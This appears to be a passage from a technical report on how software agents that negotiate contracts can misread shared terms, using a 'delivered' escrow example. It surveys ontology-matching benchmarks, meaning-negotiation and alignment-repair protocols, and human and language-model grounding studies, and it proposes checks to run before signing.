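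The damage comes from the relation as much as from the pair. Take each status to mean that an order has reached that stage. Equality then makes two claims:

- every order that is "delivered" for the buyer is "delivered" for the seller;
- every order that is "delivered" for the seller is "delivered" for the buyer.

Goods that are "delivered" in the buyer's sense are also "delivered" in the seller's, because goods that the warehouse has unloaded must earlier have left with the carrier. The reverse is false, but the escrow relies on it. The buyer's "delivered" is therefore narrower than the seller's. If the mapping used that relation, the buyer's record would still prove that the seller had handed over the goods, but the seller's record could not release the payment.

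### Checking a mapping for logical conflicts

A program can catch some wrong correspondences by merging the two vocabularies and checking what follows. Rovai (2026), in *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, applied two tests to mappings that link the Information Exchange Standard (IES), a vocabulary for exchanging information across the UK government, to other published vocabularies. A mapping is coherent if every class that could have members before the merge still can. It is conservative if the merge implies no new claim of the form "every A is a B" about two terms from the same original vocabulary.

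One of those vocabularies, BOT, describes the layout of buildings. It classes buildings, storeys and spaces as zones. Its "Element" class covers building components, such as walls, and no element can be a zone. In IES, "Element" is the most general class and includes buildings. The matching program equated the two "Element" classes, and did the same for the building, storey and space classes. Every IES building then had to be both an element and a zone, which BOT's rules don't allow, and eight classes in the two vocabularies could no longer have any members.

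To test the relations, Rovai compared the broader classes above each pair of terms. If the second term falls under all the translated classes above the first and under others as well, it is more specific, so the program weakens "equals" to "is narrower than" or "is broader than", depending on the direction. It weakened 56 of the 90 correspondences the matching program had proposed. This step reduced the number of new "every A is a B" claims that the mappings forced onto the original vocabularies from 526 to zero. Human review without the weakening removed false friends such as "Element" but still left 73 such claims. A reviewer can easily accept that two terms mean the same and miss that one is narrower.

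With both steps, eleven of twelve mappings passed both tests. When Rovai merged three of the successful mappings, all for buildings, five classes in one vocabulary could no longer have any members. IES and the Brick vocabulary used "floor" in different senses, and the conflict appeared only when BOT's statements about which classes exclude each other were included. An agent that deals with several partners through one common vocabulary should therefore have all its mappings tested together.

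The "delivered" error would probably pass these tests. A reasoner could detect the error if the seller's vocabulary specified that "delivered" goods are with the carrier, the buyer's specified that they are in the warehouse, and either vocabulary included a rule that goods cannot be in both places. A bare list of order statuses contains none of this information.

### Precision, recall and reference mappings

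To measure a matching program, researchers compare its output *A* with a reference mapping *R*, which experts have usually compiled or checked by hand:

- precision = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A*|, the share of proposed correspondences that are right;
- recall = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|, the share of right correspondences that the program found;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are.

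The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run yearly comparisons on this basis for two decades. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systems and 12 test tracks. The organizers' baseline pairs terms with identical labels. On human and mouse anatomy, it produced 946 pairs with a precision of 0.997, so only about three were wrong, but it missed 38% of the pairs in the reference alignment. On vocabularies for organizing conferences, its precision was 0.76. How far two agents can rely on an identical word therefore depends heavily on the field.

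A reference mapping is also a human judgment. For the conference vocabularies, the organizers keep a second version that gives each correspondence a score equal to the share of a group of people who agreed with it. Euzenat (2007), in *Semantic Precision and Recall for Ontology Alignment Evaluation*, points out that a fully correct mapping can have low precision, because the usual measure compares lists of correspondences without considering what they imply.

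### Results of the 2025 evaluation

These were the programs with the highest F1 on five kinds of vocabulary:

| Vocabularies | Program | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and mouse anatomy | Matcha | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Organizing conferences | ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Circular economy (reuse and recycling) | LogMap | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Conferences, in two different languages | LSMatch-Multilingual | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
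| Industrial product classifications, all relations | MDMapper | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The last row, an average over five pairs of classifications, matters most for trade. One pair is GPC, which GS1 maintains, and UNSPSC, a classification for purchasing. Their reference mapping contains 19,620 relations. Only 255 are equalities, while 17,738 are overlaps, where two categories share some products. No program exceeded an F1 of 0.006 on this pair. With partial credit for categories that share members, the best program reached 0.09. OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* attributes the low scores on product classifications to the scarcity of equalities, and notes that most of the programs have little support for other relations.

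Language models have helped on some matching tasks. Agent-OM, a system built around them (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025, *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*), came second on anatomy with an F1 of 0.92, but on one pair of cancer vocabularies it scored 0.21, against 0.78 for the best program. LogMapLLM asks a language model only about doubtful correspondences, which raised LogMap's precision on anatomy from 0.917 to 0.964 with almost no loss of recall. Lushnei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, report that this method ranked in the top two overall on the biomedical track, but they still consider human involvement essential where mappings must be very accurate.

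Agent-OM ran on GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are well behind the models of late 2026. Newer versions would probably score higher, but it is less clear that they would stop being misled by identical words. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to pick the counterpart of a term or answer that there was none. The model got 6 of 12 questions right, and a version trained on one of the vocabularies got 7. Both did well where the labels already gave the answer and badly where the standards differed. This is weak evidence, because the test was short and the model fairly small, but the errors are of the same kind as the one with "delivered".

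Older programs rely on labels too. When Pour and colleagues gave LogMap unlabeled records about drugs and genes, it matched none. When the records had labels, it matched them, and changing the linked drugs and genes did not affect the result. Confidence values can also mislead. On the circular economy vocabularies, every correspondence that Matcha gave its highest confidence was wrong.

Human answers help if they are reliable. In a simulation on the conference vocabularies, a user who always answered correctly raised ALIN's precision from 0.65 to 0.90. When one answer in five was wrong, precision was 0.63, slightly lower than without the user. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026) presents a harder new track for the 2026 campaign. The researchers favored vocabulary pairs with few identical labels for this track.

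### Why a precision of 0.9 can fail a contract

If a search engine translates queries with a mapping whose precision is 0.9, about one translation in ten brings up the wrong documents, and the reader skips them. In a machine-verified agreement, translations take effect without anyone checking them. If the agreement relies on 20 correspondences from that mapping, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Raising that chance to 95% would take a precision of about 0.997, which matching identical labels achieved in anatomy. Low recall does less harm, because the agents can stop before signing if a term has no counterpart.

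The kind of error also matters. *The Science Data Lake* (2026) describes an open collection of data on scientific papers that links research topics to 13 ontologies by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. The paper reports a check of 300 of these links, including 100 with a similarity between 0.85 and 0.95. Of those 100, 51 joined terms with the same meaning, 49 joined related but not equivalent terms, and none joined unrelated terms. A related topic may be as useful as the exact one to someone looking for papers, but in a contract those 49 links would be errors like the one between the two "delivered" statuses.

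Sometimes the right counterpart for a term is a combination of terms. One conference vocabulary has a class for accepted papers, while another has only papers and decisions, so the equivalent in the second is a paper whose decision is "accepted". In one part of the 2025 evaluation, the organizers compared programs' combinations by hand with ones that experts had agreed on for three conference vocabularies. Matcha was the only program to enter, and none of its combinations was right. In the escrow example, even a perfect matching program could not build the buyer's "delivered" from the seller's terms, because the seller's system records nothing about the goods after the carrier takes them. The contract would need another source of evidence, such as a receipt that the warehouse signs when it unloads the truck.

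## Negotiating and repairing meanings while agents deal with each other

A mapping that a program draws up in advance may contain wrong pairs or lack pairs that the agents later need. Agents can instead settle what a word means when it first comes up, or start from an imperfect mapping and correct it whenever an interaction goes wrong. The escrow example is a good test for such procedures, because the seller marks goods "delivered" at pick-up and the buyer does so at unloading.

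### Definitions first, then examples

Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues (2007), in *Ontology negotiation in heterogeneous multi-agent systems*, describe a system called ANEMONE, in which agents explain a concept only when the need arises. Each agent puts its own name in front of its concepts. The buyer therefore receives something like "seller:delivered" and cannot mistake it for its own "delivered". A conversation can go through four steps:

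1. The speaker sends a message and marks whether the concept in it is exactly what it means or a broader one.
2. The hearer accepts the message, asks for a more specific concept, or replies that it does not know this one.
3. If the concept is unknown, the speaker defines it by its relations to concepts the two already share, such as "narrower than" or "disjoint from". The definition is good enough if the hearer can work out how the new concept relates to every concept of its own.
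4. If it is not, the speaker sends examples and counterexamples, and the hearer runs its own classifiers on them.

In the last step, the hearer calculates what share of the examples each of its own concepts accepts and what share of the counterexamples it rejects. If both shares are 100%, the hearer's concept is equal to the speaker's. If it accepts only some of the examples but rejects all the counterexamples, it is narrower. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the researchers loosened these rules and treated two concepts as equal if both shares were at least 75%, and as disjoint if the hearer's concept accepted at most 40% of the examples.

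The researchers tried the system on four agents that represented the news services of the BBC, Moreover, Reuters and Yahoo. The agents collected about 200 articles per topic over two months to train their classifiers. In nine conversations, the agents worked out most relations correctly, for example that Yahoo's "NBA" is narrower than Moreover's "Basketball". But Moreover's agent concluded that Yahoo's sports news had nothing to do with boxing, because its boxing classifier accepted only 3% of the examples. The 40% threshold makes this error hard to avoid, since a classifier for a small part of a topic will never accept that much of a fair sample of the whole. Reuters' agent judged its "Science" equal to Yahoo's "Science News" although its classifier accepted only 76% of the examples. The researchers chose loose thresholds because a few misfiled articles do little harm.

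The seller and the buyer could discover the difference before their first deal, because the seller has to explain "delivered" as soon as it uses the word. Suppose the seller sends 100 snapshots of past orders that it counted as "delivered" at the time, along with counterexamples, all of which the buyer's concept rejects. If the goods were still on the truck in 30 snapshots, the buyer's concept accepts 70% of the examples, and the buyer correctly concludes that its own "delivered" is narrower. If they were on the truck in only 20, it accepts 80%, which is enough for the two concepts to count as equal, and the escrow pays too early. If the seller sends only orders that have long since arrived, the buyer accepts all of them, and even the strictest threshold will not reveal the difference.

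For a term that moves money, the buyer should therefore pick some of the cases itself and set the thresholds at or near 100%. With thresholds this strict, however, a single classifier mistake can make one of two equal concepts look narrower than the other. The method also assumes that the buyer can recognize its own concept in the examples, which here means having the warehouse's records for those orders.

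### Arguing over a candidate pair

Two agents can also start with a mapping from an outside service and argue about its pairs. In *Agent-based Argumentation for Ontology Alignments*, Laera, Tamma and colleagues define an argument as a triple ⟨*G*, *m*, *σ*⟩, where *G* is the reason, *m* is the candidate pair, and *σ* is + if the argument is for the pair or − if it is against. Reasons come in five types, based on the two terms' names, properties, neighbors in the vocabulary, known instances, or formal meaning. An argument for a pair and an argument against it attack each other.

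Each agent privately ranks the types of argument. An attack fails for an agent that prefers the attacked argument's type to the attacker's. The agent then looks for the largest sets of arguments that contain no successful attack and can counter every attack from outside. It may find several. The "agreed" mapping consists of the pairs whose supporting arguments appear in every such set of every agent. The "agreeable" mapping adds pairs whose supporting arguments appear in at least one set of each agent.

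In the paper's example, a service proposes that "Press" in one vocabulary equals "Periodical" in another. Both terms have magazines and newspapers below them, which supports the match, but their names and the terms above them differ, which counts against it. An agent that ranks names above neighboring terms must reject the match. An agent with the opposite ranking could accept it, because for that agent the two arguments about neighboring terms cancel out. The two agents don't adopt the match because the first cannot accept it. The paper contains no experiments, so this example is the only evidence of how the method behaves.

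The seller can argue that its "delivered" matches the buyer's because the labels are identical, and the buyer can object that the timestamps of past orders disagree. If both agents rank names above instances, they accept the wrong match, however many orders contradict it. If the buyer ranks instances first, no set of arguments that it accepts includes the seller's, so the agents reject the match before any money moves. The mismatch shows up through the buyer's counterargument, so the agents detect it only if the buyer has looked at the records.

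Each agent therefore has a veto, which protects the buyer but is open to abuse. Elsewhere in the example, two agents would accept two pairs, but Laera and colleagues point out that an agent could reject them by changing its ranking. The method cannot distinguish a ranking based on what an agent knows about its vocabulary from one it adopted to escape an obligation.

A later protocol requires less disclosure. In Santos, Tamma and colleagues' *A Dialogue Protocol to Support Meaning Negotiation* (2016), agents reveal evidence one relation at a time and only on request. Each agent scores the evidence for a pair of terms by its own measure, multiplying the average similarity of the *n* relations compared so far by 1 − 1/(2(*n* + 1)). In the paper's example, Alice and Bob both need a score of 0.55. After two comparisons Bob's score is 0.53, so he asks for more evidence. After a third it is 0.551,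 and the two agree on the pair. By the formula, Bob's average similarity fell from about 0.64 to 0.63, and his score rose only because there was more evidence. That would be a poor rule for a contract, because if two terms disagree on one kind of order, their similarities elsewhere cannot make up for it.

### A word's role in the dialogue

Agents may be unable to show each other examples or any part of their vocabularies. *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment* (Atencia and Schorlemmer, 2012) proposes that they learn what a word means from where it occurs in a dialogue. Each agent follows its own protocol, a diagram of states with the messages it can send or receive in each. When an unknown word arrives, the agent compares it only with messages of the same kind, such as requests or promises, that it expects in that state. It matches the word to one of these and continues the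 dialogue. If the dialogue ends well, the agent gives that match more weight, and after many dialogues it prefers matches that have usually led to success.

This requires a signal that a dialogue has succeeded. In an earlier version of the method, Atencia and Schorlemmer's *I-SSA* (2008), an agent that believes the dialogue is over announces this, and the other agent confirms or denies it. A denial, a word that fits none of the expected messages, or a silence that lasts too long counts as a failure.

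Their example of an auction shows how little this signal can reveal. An English-speaking auctioneer and a Spanish-speaking bidder quickly match "start" with "ronda" and "bid" with "postura", because nothing else fits at those points. At the end of a round the auctioneer announces either "sold" or "withdrawn", and the bidder expects either "remate" (sold) or "sin ganador" (no winner). Whichever words they match, both agents return to the start of the next round, so the bidder can take "withdrawn" to mean "sold" in every auction and each auction will still count as a success.

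The method could not only miss the difference in what "delivered" means but also reinforce the wrong mapping. Suppose the seller's agent sends "delivered" and then waits for its money. The buyer's agent expects one of two messages, "shipped", after which it would wait for another message, or "delivered", after which it would pay. If it matches the seller's message to its own "delivered", it pays, both agents reach the end, and the wrong pair gains weight. If it correctly matches the message to "shipped", each agent waits for the other until time runs out, and the right pair counts as a failure. The buyer's agent will therefore hold the wrong mapping more firmly the longer the two deal with each other.

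The remedy is a better definition of success, which Atencia and Schorlemmer suggest could take into account whether the agents later kept the commitments they made in the dialogue. If a transaction counted as a success only when the warehouse had signed for the goods by the time of payment, the first order still in transit would reveal the difference, but the buyer would already have paid for it.

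### Adjusting an outside mapping by experience

Learning every word from scratch takes many dialogues, while an outside mapping is available at once but contains errors. Chocron and Schorlemmer, in *Attuning Ontology Alignments to Semantically Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Interactions* (2016), combine the two. An agent starts with the confidence values of the outside mapping and lowers them after failures. If a dialogue fails, the last pair the agent chose gets the new value

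(1 − *α*) × old value − *α* × *C*,

where *α* controls how fast the agent forgets and *C* is the penalty. For each earlier pair, the agent instead adds *α* times the best value available at the next step. A choice thus keeps its value if the dialogue went on to make sense, and loses value if only poor options followed. Once a pair has led to success, the agent goes by its record of successes.

The researchers tested this on a travel agent and a customer who use different words for the same steps. The outside mapping wrongly paired the customer's "Single" with the travel agent's "RoundTrip". The agents dealt with each other 60 times under each method:

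| Method | Successful dealings | Dealings until they always understood each other |
|---|---|---|
| Outside mapping only | 30% | never |
| Experience only | 92% | 7.1 |
| Mapping, then past successes | 81% | 20.1 |
| Mapping, lowered after failures | 96% | 3.9 |

The third method did worse than experience alone because the agents kept following the wrong pair and learned nothing when it failed. With the fourth method, they dropped the wrong pair after one failed interaction.

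A larger experiment used random protocols with 90 states and mappings whose precision and recall ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. The agents practiced between 4 and 400 times, then interacted 100 more times without learning. The fourth method reached about 90% success after roughly 60 practice interactions. Low recall hurt more than low precision, because an agent expects only a few words at any point and a wrong pair in the mapping seldom involves one of them. For the escrow, precision still matters more. Agents in the experiment could fail dozens of times without harm, but a buyer could do the same only with simulated or very small orders.

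Suppose the buyer's agent starts with a confidence of 1 that the seller's "delivered" matches its own "delivered", and 0 that it matches its own "shipped". Success again requires a signature from the warehouse. With the settings from the larger experiment (*α* = 0.3, *C* = 1), the first failure lowers confidence in the wrong match to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the second lowers it to 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.02. That is below 0, so in the third dealing the buyer's agent would try "shipped" and then wait for a message about unloading, which the seller's system never sends. Chocron and Schorlemmer assume that the two protocols differ only in their words. Here they differ in their steps, so the parties would have to add a step, such as the warehouse's receipt.

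The order of events matters too. If the first shipment were one of the rare short trips that arrive within the hour, the wrong pair would succeed. The agent would then repeat that pair without counting later failures against it, so only an occasional random choice could lead the agent to "shipped".

### Repairing a mapping after each failure

Agents can also look for errors deliberately. In 2014, Euzenat set up a game in which agents start with random mappings and repair them one failure at a time. One agent picks an object and asks another where it belongs. The second agent answers through the mapping, and the first agent compares the answer with its own classification. If the two conflict, the first agent changes the pair in the mapping that produced the answer. *Interaction-Based Ontology Alignment Repair with Expansion and Relaxation* (2017) repeats the experiment with new repair rules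 and corrected measurements.

The simplest rule deletes the pair. A gentler one replaces "equals" with the half of the claim that the object has not disproved. The most elaborate also adds weaker pairs that the old one implied, with a broader term on one side or a narrower one on the other. Four agents played 10,000 games in each of ten runs:

| Mapping or repair rule | Success rate | Precision | Recall |
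|---|---|---|---|
| Initial random mappings | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Delete the failed pair | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Weaken it and add implied pairs | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| The same, with some less specific answers | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| The same, with new random pairs as well | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Agents that only delete pairs from their mappings almost never fail, because they have almost no pairs left to use. Agents that weaken pairs and add implied ones succeed about as often, but some of their pairs are wrong. Euzenat calls these wrong pairs shadowed and compares them to the rule that birds fly unless they are emus. If every emu is covered by a more specific, correct pair, the false claim that all birds fly never causes a failure, so agents have no reason to repair it.

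Agents can test shadowed pairs by sometimes giving a less specific answer than they could. When they used an applicable pair only 80% of the time and otherwise moved on to a more general one, precision rose to 1.00 under every repair rule. A repaired mapping can therefore become correct, provided the agents try pairs they would never use in their ordinary dealings. The vocabularies were small and artificial, and each object either had a feature or lacked it, so real terms with unclear boundaries would probably be harder to repair.

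Van den Berg, Atencia and Euzenat (2020), in *Agent Ontology Alignment Repair through Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, used formal proofs to study the same game. They found that one of the rules can add a pair that the failed object disproves. They also proved that every rule loses information, because the agents change the mapping but do not remember the object that caused the failure. Two contracting agents can avoid this by keeping a list of failed cases and checking every later version of the mapping against it.

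The game suits "delivered" because the agents can play it with old records and risk no money. The buyer picks a past order and a random moment in its history, then asks the seller for the order's status at that moment. The agents discover the difference the first time they pick a moment when the goods were on the truck. If the goods were on the truck in one snapshot in five, this takes five games on average, and the chance of missing the difference in 20 games is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. One of the repair rules would then correctly establish that the buyer's "delivered" is narrower than the seller's, which is the relation the escrow needs, and that the seller's "delivered" is no broader than the buyer's "shipped".

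But the agents can use the records to test only situations that have occurred. If a carrier transported every past order, no game will show whether "delivered" covers goods that the buyer collects with its own truck. The agents would have to invent such cases and classify them before they sign.

### When one side gains from the misunderstanding

The agents in these experiments all tried to understand each other, but a seller who wants its money on Monday has other motives. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that agents' interests can conflict even without fraud, since each agent has the least work to do if the others adopt its vocabulary. They also warn that a central translation service might have its own agenda and mistranslate on purpose.

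How much a dishonest seller can achieve depends on what it controls. If it picks the examples, it can leave out the orders that were on the truck. In an argument, it can insist that identical names settle the matter, but the buyer can refuse to accept this. When both agents have to confirm that a dealing succeeded, the seller can always say yes, so only the buyer's answer is useful. But the buyer could deny a success to avoid paying. An outside record, such as the warehouse's receipt, would help in all three cases, as long as the buyer does not own the warehouse.

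Keeping a record of what each side said also helps. *Negotiation/argumentation techniques among agents complying to different ontologies* (Euzenat, Laera and colleagues, 2006) describes a "commitment store", a record, visible to other agents, of what an agent has publicly endorsed. A seller that had accepted in the store that its definition of "delivered" was broader than the buyer's could not easily claim otherwise once payment was due.

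The programs in these studies had one advantage over agents built on today's language models, which is that they had to ask about foreign words. ANEMONE's agents, for example, did not know what a foreign word meant until somebody explained it. A language model already has a firm interpretation of "delivered". This saves most of the work of explaining ordinary words, but the model may not ask whether the other party means the same thing. Parties can make sure the question is settled by writing "seller:delivered" and "buyer:delivered" into the agreement as separate terms and having the checker reject any substitution of one for the other until both sides have signed a relation between them.

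## Checking understanding in conversation

People, like language models, already know most of the words they come across, yet they notice and repair many misunderstandings as they talk. Philosophers and psychologists have described how people do this, and two agents could use some of the same methods before they sign an agreement.

### What the parties take for granted

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker modeled conversation with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The common ground of a conversation is what the participants take for granted and take each other to take for granted. Their context set *C* contains every world in which all of that is true. Someone who asserts *p* proposes to remove the worlds in which *p* is false, and if nobody objects, the context set becomes

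*C*′ = *C* ∩ *p*,

where *p* stands for the set of worlds in which it is true.

Suppose the seller and the buyer in the escrow example both take for granted that the goods exist and that nobody has lost them. That leaves three worlds:

- *w*₁: the goods are in the seller's storeroom;
- *w*₂: the goods are on the truck;
- *w*₃: the goods are in the buyer's warehouse.

The seller's agent writes, "The order is delivered." In the seller's sense, this is true in *w*₂ and *w*₃, so the seller's context set shrinks to {*w*₂, *w*₃}. In the buyer's sense, it is true only in *w*₃, so the buyer's context set shrinks to {*w*₃}. If the buyer's agent answers "Noted," both agents carry on as though their context sets still matched.

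Most of what they write next, such as "Please send the invoice", will fit both sets. "The truck should arrive on Thursday" does not, because it cannot be true in *w*₃, so the buyer's agent would have a reason to object. A message reveals the difference only if it bears on a world that one side has ruled out and the other has not. Asking "Is an order delivered while it is on the truck?" would reveal it immediately.

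Speakers can also change the common ground without asserting anything. A clause that begins "the usual return period starts on delivery" presupposes that there is a usual return period. A reader who has never heard of one may start to take it for granted, which linguists call accommodation. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked three language models questions that presupposed something false about German parties. One question was whether voters resented that the far-right AfD did not favor permanent border controls between EU states. The party does favor them, but Llama 3 replied that many voters seemed angry that it did not. Newer models may do better, but an agent reviewing a draft contract can make the same kind of mistake.

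### How people check

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses "grounding" to mean the work of establishing that something said has been understood. In one of its recorded examples, Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a "j- car". Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she answers "no". Alan uttered his question in the first line, but he succeeded in asking it only once Barbara had understood it.

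A contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, A says something to B and expects evidence of a certain strength that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence and expects A to recognize it. The contribution is complete when both believe that B has understood A "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

When A speaks to B, B may not notice, may notice without catching the words, may catch the words without understanding them, or may understand. Software can easily confirm that a message arrived with its words intact, as Walmart's 997 reply does for a shipping notice. Understanding is harder to confirm. People look for evidence of it in acknowledgments such as "uh huh", in a reply that fits, and in continued attention. A reply can also reveal a misunderstanding. When a woman in a Marx Brothers film asks Chico where she can get hold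 of him, he takes "get hold of" literally and warns her that he is ticklish.

How much evidence of understanding people want depends on the purpose of the conversation. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back in more than 70% of cases, which few people would do with gossip. Two partners can also set different criteria for understanding. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old son has understood an instruction long after the son is satisfied. In a contract, the party that would lose money through a misunderstanding has reason to be stricter, like the father, so its criterion should prevail.

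People also try to minimize their combined work in a conversation. Clark and Brennan call this the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why a speaker offers a rough description and lets the listener correct it instead of taking longer to prepare a perfect one. Someone giving assembly instructions says "take the spout", waits for "okay", and only then explains where to put it. Another speaker says "a man called Annegra?" and the listener supplies the right name, Allegra.

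The effort needed to check understanding depends on the medium. Face to face, people can see and hear each other and respond at the same moment. Email offers none of this, but people can reread messages and revise their own before sending them. Agents that exchange text can do both, and an extra question takes them only a second or two, so checking should take them less effort than it takes almost any pair of people. However, they lack the evidence that people give unintentionally, such as a puzzled look or a pause, and a model that has misread a term can answer as fluently as one that has read it correctly.

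### Tangrams and baskets

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports the classic experiment on checking understanding in conversation. Two students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures made from tangram pieces. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times with the same figures in different orders. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) quote a director whose first description of one figure began "resembles someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs". Directors used about 41 words per figure in the first trial and about 8 in the sixth, because by then each pair had settled on a short name for each figure.

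Such a short name works only for people who know how the pair arrived at it. In later experiments by Schober and Clark, people who listened to such conversations but could not ask questions identified the figures less accurately than the matchers did. A judge appointed to interpret a contract from the agents' messages is in the same position as these listeners. The agents should therefore write the full definition into the agreement next to any shorthand they develop.

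Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the task over four rounds in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, using typed messages and photographs of 12 baskets. The matcher's pictures also included four extra baskets. The 89 pairs covered every combination of person and AI as director and matcher. The AI was GPT-5.2, a model that can interpret images, with its reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly.

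Pairs of people placed about 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and more than 90% in the last, and they used fewer words each round. Accuracy for pairs of AIs fell from 92.2% to 76.6%. The AIs used about three times as many words as people at the start, and they did not use fewer later. When an AI directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round, partly because the AI began to describe baskets in the wrong order. When a person directed an AI, first-round accuracy was the lowest of the four pairings and did not improve.

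The AI matchers failed even though they often repeated the director's whole description and, in some sessions, ended every turn with a question. Sometimes the question prompted a correction, and the matcher still chose the wrong basket. People did better, though they mostly typed "ok" or "got it".

In small follow-up tests, GPT-5.2 pairs with reasoning switched on were between 83% and 100% accurate in every round. Zeng and colleagues point out that accuracy did not rise steadily, but these pairs had little room to improve, and one wrong basket in a single run lowers accuracy by 8 points. Reasoning may well have removed much of the problem. Pairs of different models did worse. When GPT-5.2 directed Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy was 25% in the first round and 8% in the last. With the roles reversed, it rose from 33% to 63%. Each test ran only once or twice, so the exact figures mean little. But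 two agents that negotiate a contract will often come from different companies, and good results between copies of one model may not carry over.

### Why certainty is out of reach

On Stalnaker's definition, something is common ground when both parties accept it, both believe that both accept it, both believe that both believe this, and so on without end. The corresponding state of knowledge is common knowledge. If *E p* means that everyone knows *p*, then *p* is common knowledge when *E p*, *E E p*, *E E E p* and so on are all true.

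Computer scientists use a story about two generals to show how demanding this is. The generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy between them. They win if they attack together, and whoever attacks alone is destroyed. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. General B sends a confirmation but does not know whether that arrived. If A confirms the confirmation, A has the same problem again.

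No plan can solve this. Suppose one did, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which both generals attack. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if the enemy had captured the messenger. The plan never lets one general attack alone, so the other would attack too. One fewer message would then have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. The only plan left is for the generals to attack without any messages, which neither would risk. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved more generally in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that if a channel can lose messages, no exchange over it can turn a new fact into common knowledge, however many messages get through.

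People seldom need an endless chain of confirmations. According to Clark and Brennan, the chain ends because some kinds of evidence need no confirmation of their own. When a library caller reads out "F six two", the clerk repeats it, the caller says "yes", and the clerk's "thanks very much" moves the conversation on. A small risk is also often acceptable. Suppose General A sends General B ten messengers, each with a 10% chance of capture, and attacks regardless. If B attacks as soon as one arrives and the captures are independent, A attacks alone only once in ten billion times.

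A contract can also let the two sides act at different times. The checker can hold both signatures and treat the agreement as binding when the second arrives, and either agent can look this up if a confirmation goes missing. In the travel contract, the escrow returns to the family after 30 days regardless of what the agents know about each other. The generals agreed on what "dawn" meant, but the seller's agent and the buyer's agent understand "delivered" differently, and more receipts for a message containing the word would not resolve that difference.

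### What to settle before signing

Agents can use the methods people use, but the Zeng experiment suggests that they should have to show their understanding through a decision. For each term that affects who owes what, they could go through these steps:

1. One agent restates the term in different words, for example "By 'delivered', you mean that the carrier has collected the goods." Repeating the definition word for word shows only that the words arrived.
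2. The other agent confirms or corrects the restatement.
3. Each agent proposes a borderline case, chosen so that the plausible readings of the term lead to different payments. "The goods are on the truck" is one.
4. Both agents give a verdict on every case, without seeing the other's answer first.
5. They write the cases and the agreed verdicts into the contract. If the verdicts differ, they change the definition and start again.

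The fourth step matters because a model that sees the other side's verdict may just agree with it. The agents can prevent this by exchanging a cryptographic fingerprint of each answer combined with a random number before they reveal the answers. Neither can then change its answer without the other noticing.

With ten terms and two cases per term, the two agents give 40 verdicts in total, which takes about a minute. A few cases will reveal only differences that are large or well anticipated, and estimating how often the agents would disagree on ordinary cases requires statistical testing. But even one question about the truck would have stopped the escrow from paying on Monday.

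### How "agreed" hides a difference

If the buyer's agent replies only "agreed", the seller learns almost nothing about whether the buyer's agent understood. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that a listener who lets the conversation continue signals understanding whether or not there is any. The listener may not have noticed a mistake, or may want to hide one. Silence has the same weakness, because a protocol that treats a clause as accepted if nobody objects within an hour cannot distinguish an agent that understood the clause from one that never processed it.

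Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) caution in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* that language models can repeat a partner's words and confirm things merely because such phrases are common in their training text. Their benchmark therefore assesses whether a person and an AI coordinate their actions on a shared puzzle.

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, draws on nine fields of research to classify the ways in which meanings diverge. Let *M* be the meaning that the speaker wanted to convey and *M̂* the one that the listener reconstructed. There is a misunderstanding if

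*d*(*M*, *M̂*) ≥ *τ*,

where *d* measures the difference and *τ* is the point at which it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion. If the seller records a pick-up two minutes earlier than the carrier does, the difference normally falls below *τ*. If it leads to payment three days early, it does not. A misunderstanding can go undetected, come to light without being resolved, or come to light and be resolved. Disagreement doesn't count, because a party that rejects a clause may have understood it perfectly.

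Abbaschian identifies eleven mechanisms and places them at eight points between forming a meaning and repairing a misunderstanding. Eight mechanisms create a difference, two make it worse, and one determines whether anybody notices. The examples here apply them to the sale of goods:

| Mechanism | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent underspecification | creates | The buyer has not decided whether "delivered" includes inspection. |
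| Common-ground overestimation | creates | The seller assumes that every buyer knows its status codes. |
| Perspective-taking failure | creates | The buyer has the seller's list of codes but reads them in its own sense. |
| Encoding ambiguity | creates | "Within five days" can mean calendar days or working days. |
| Referential misalignment | creates | "The warehouse" is a different building for each side. |
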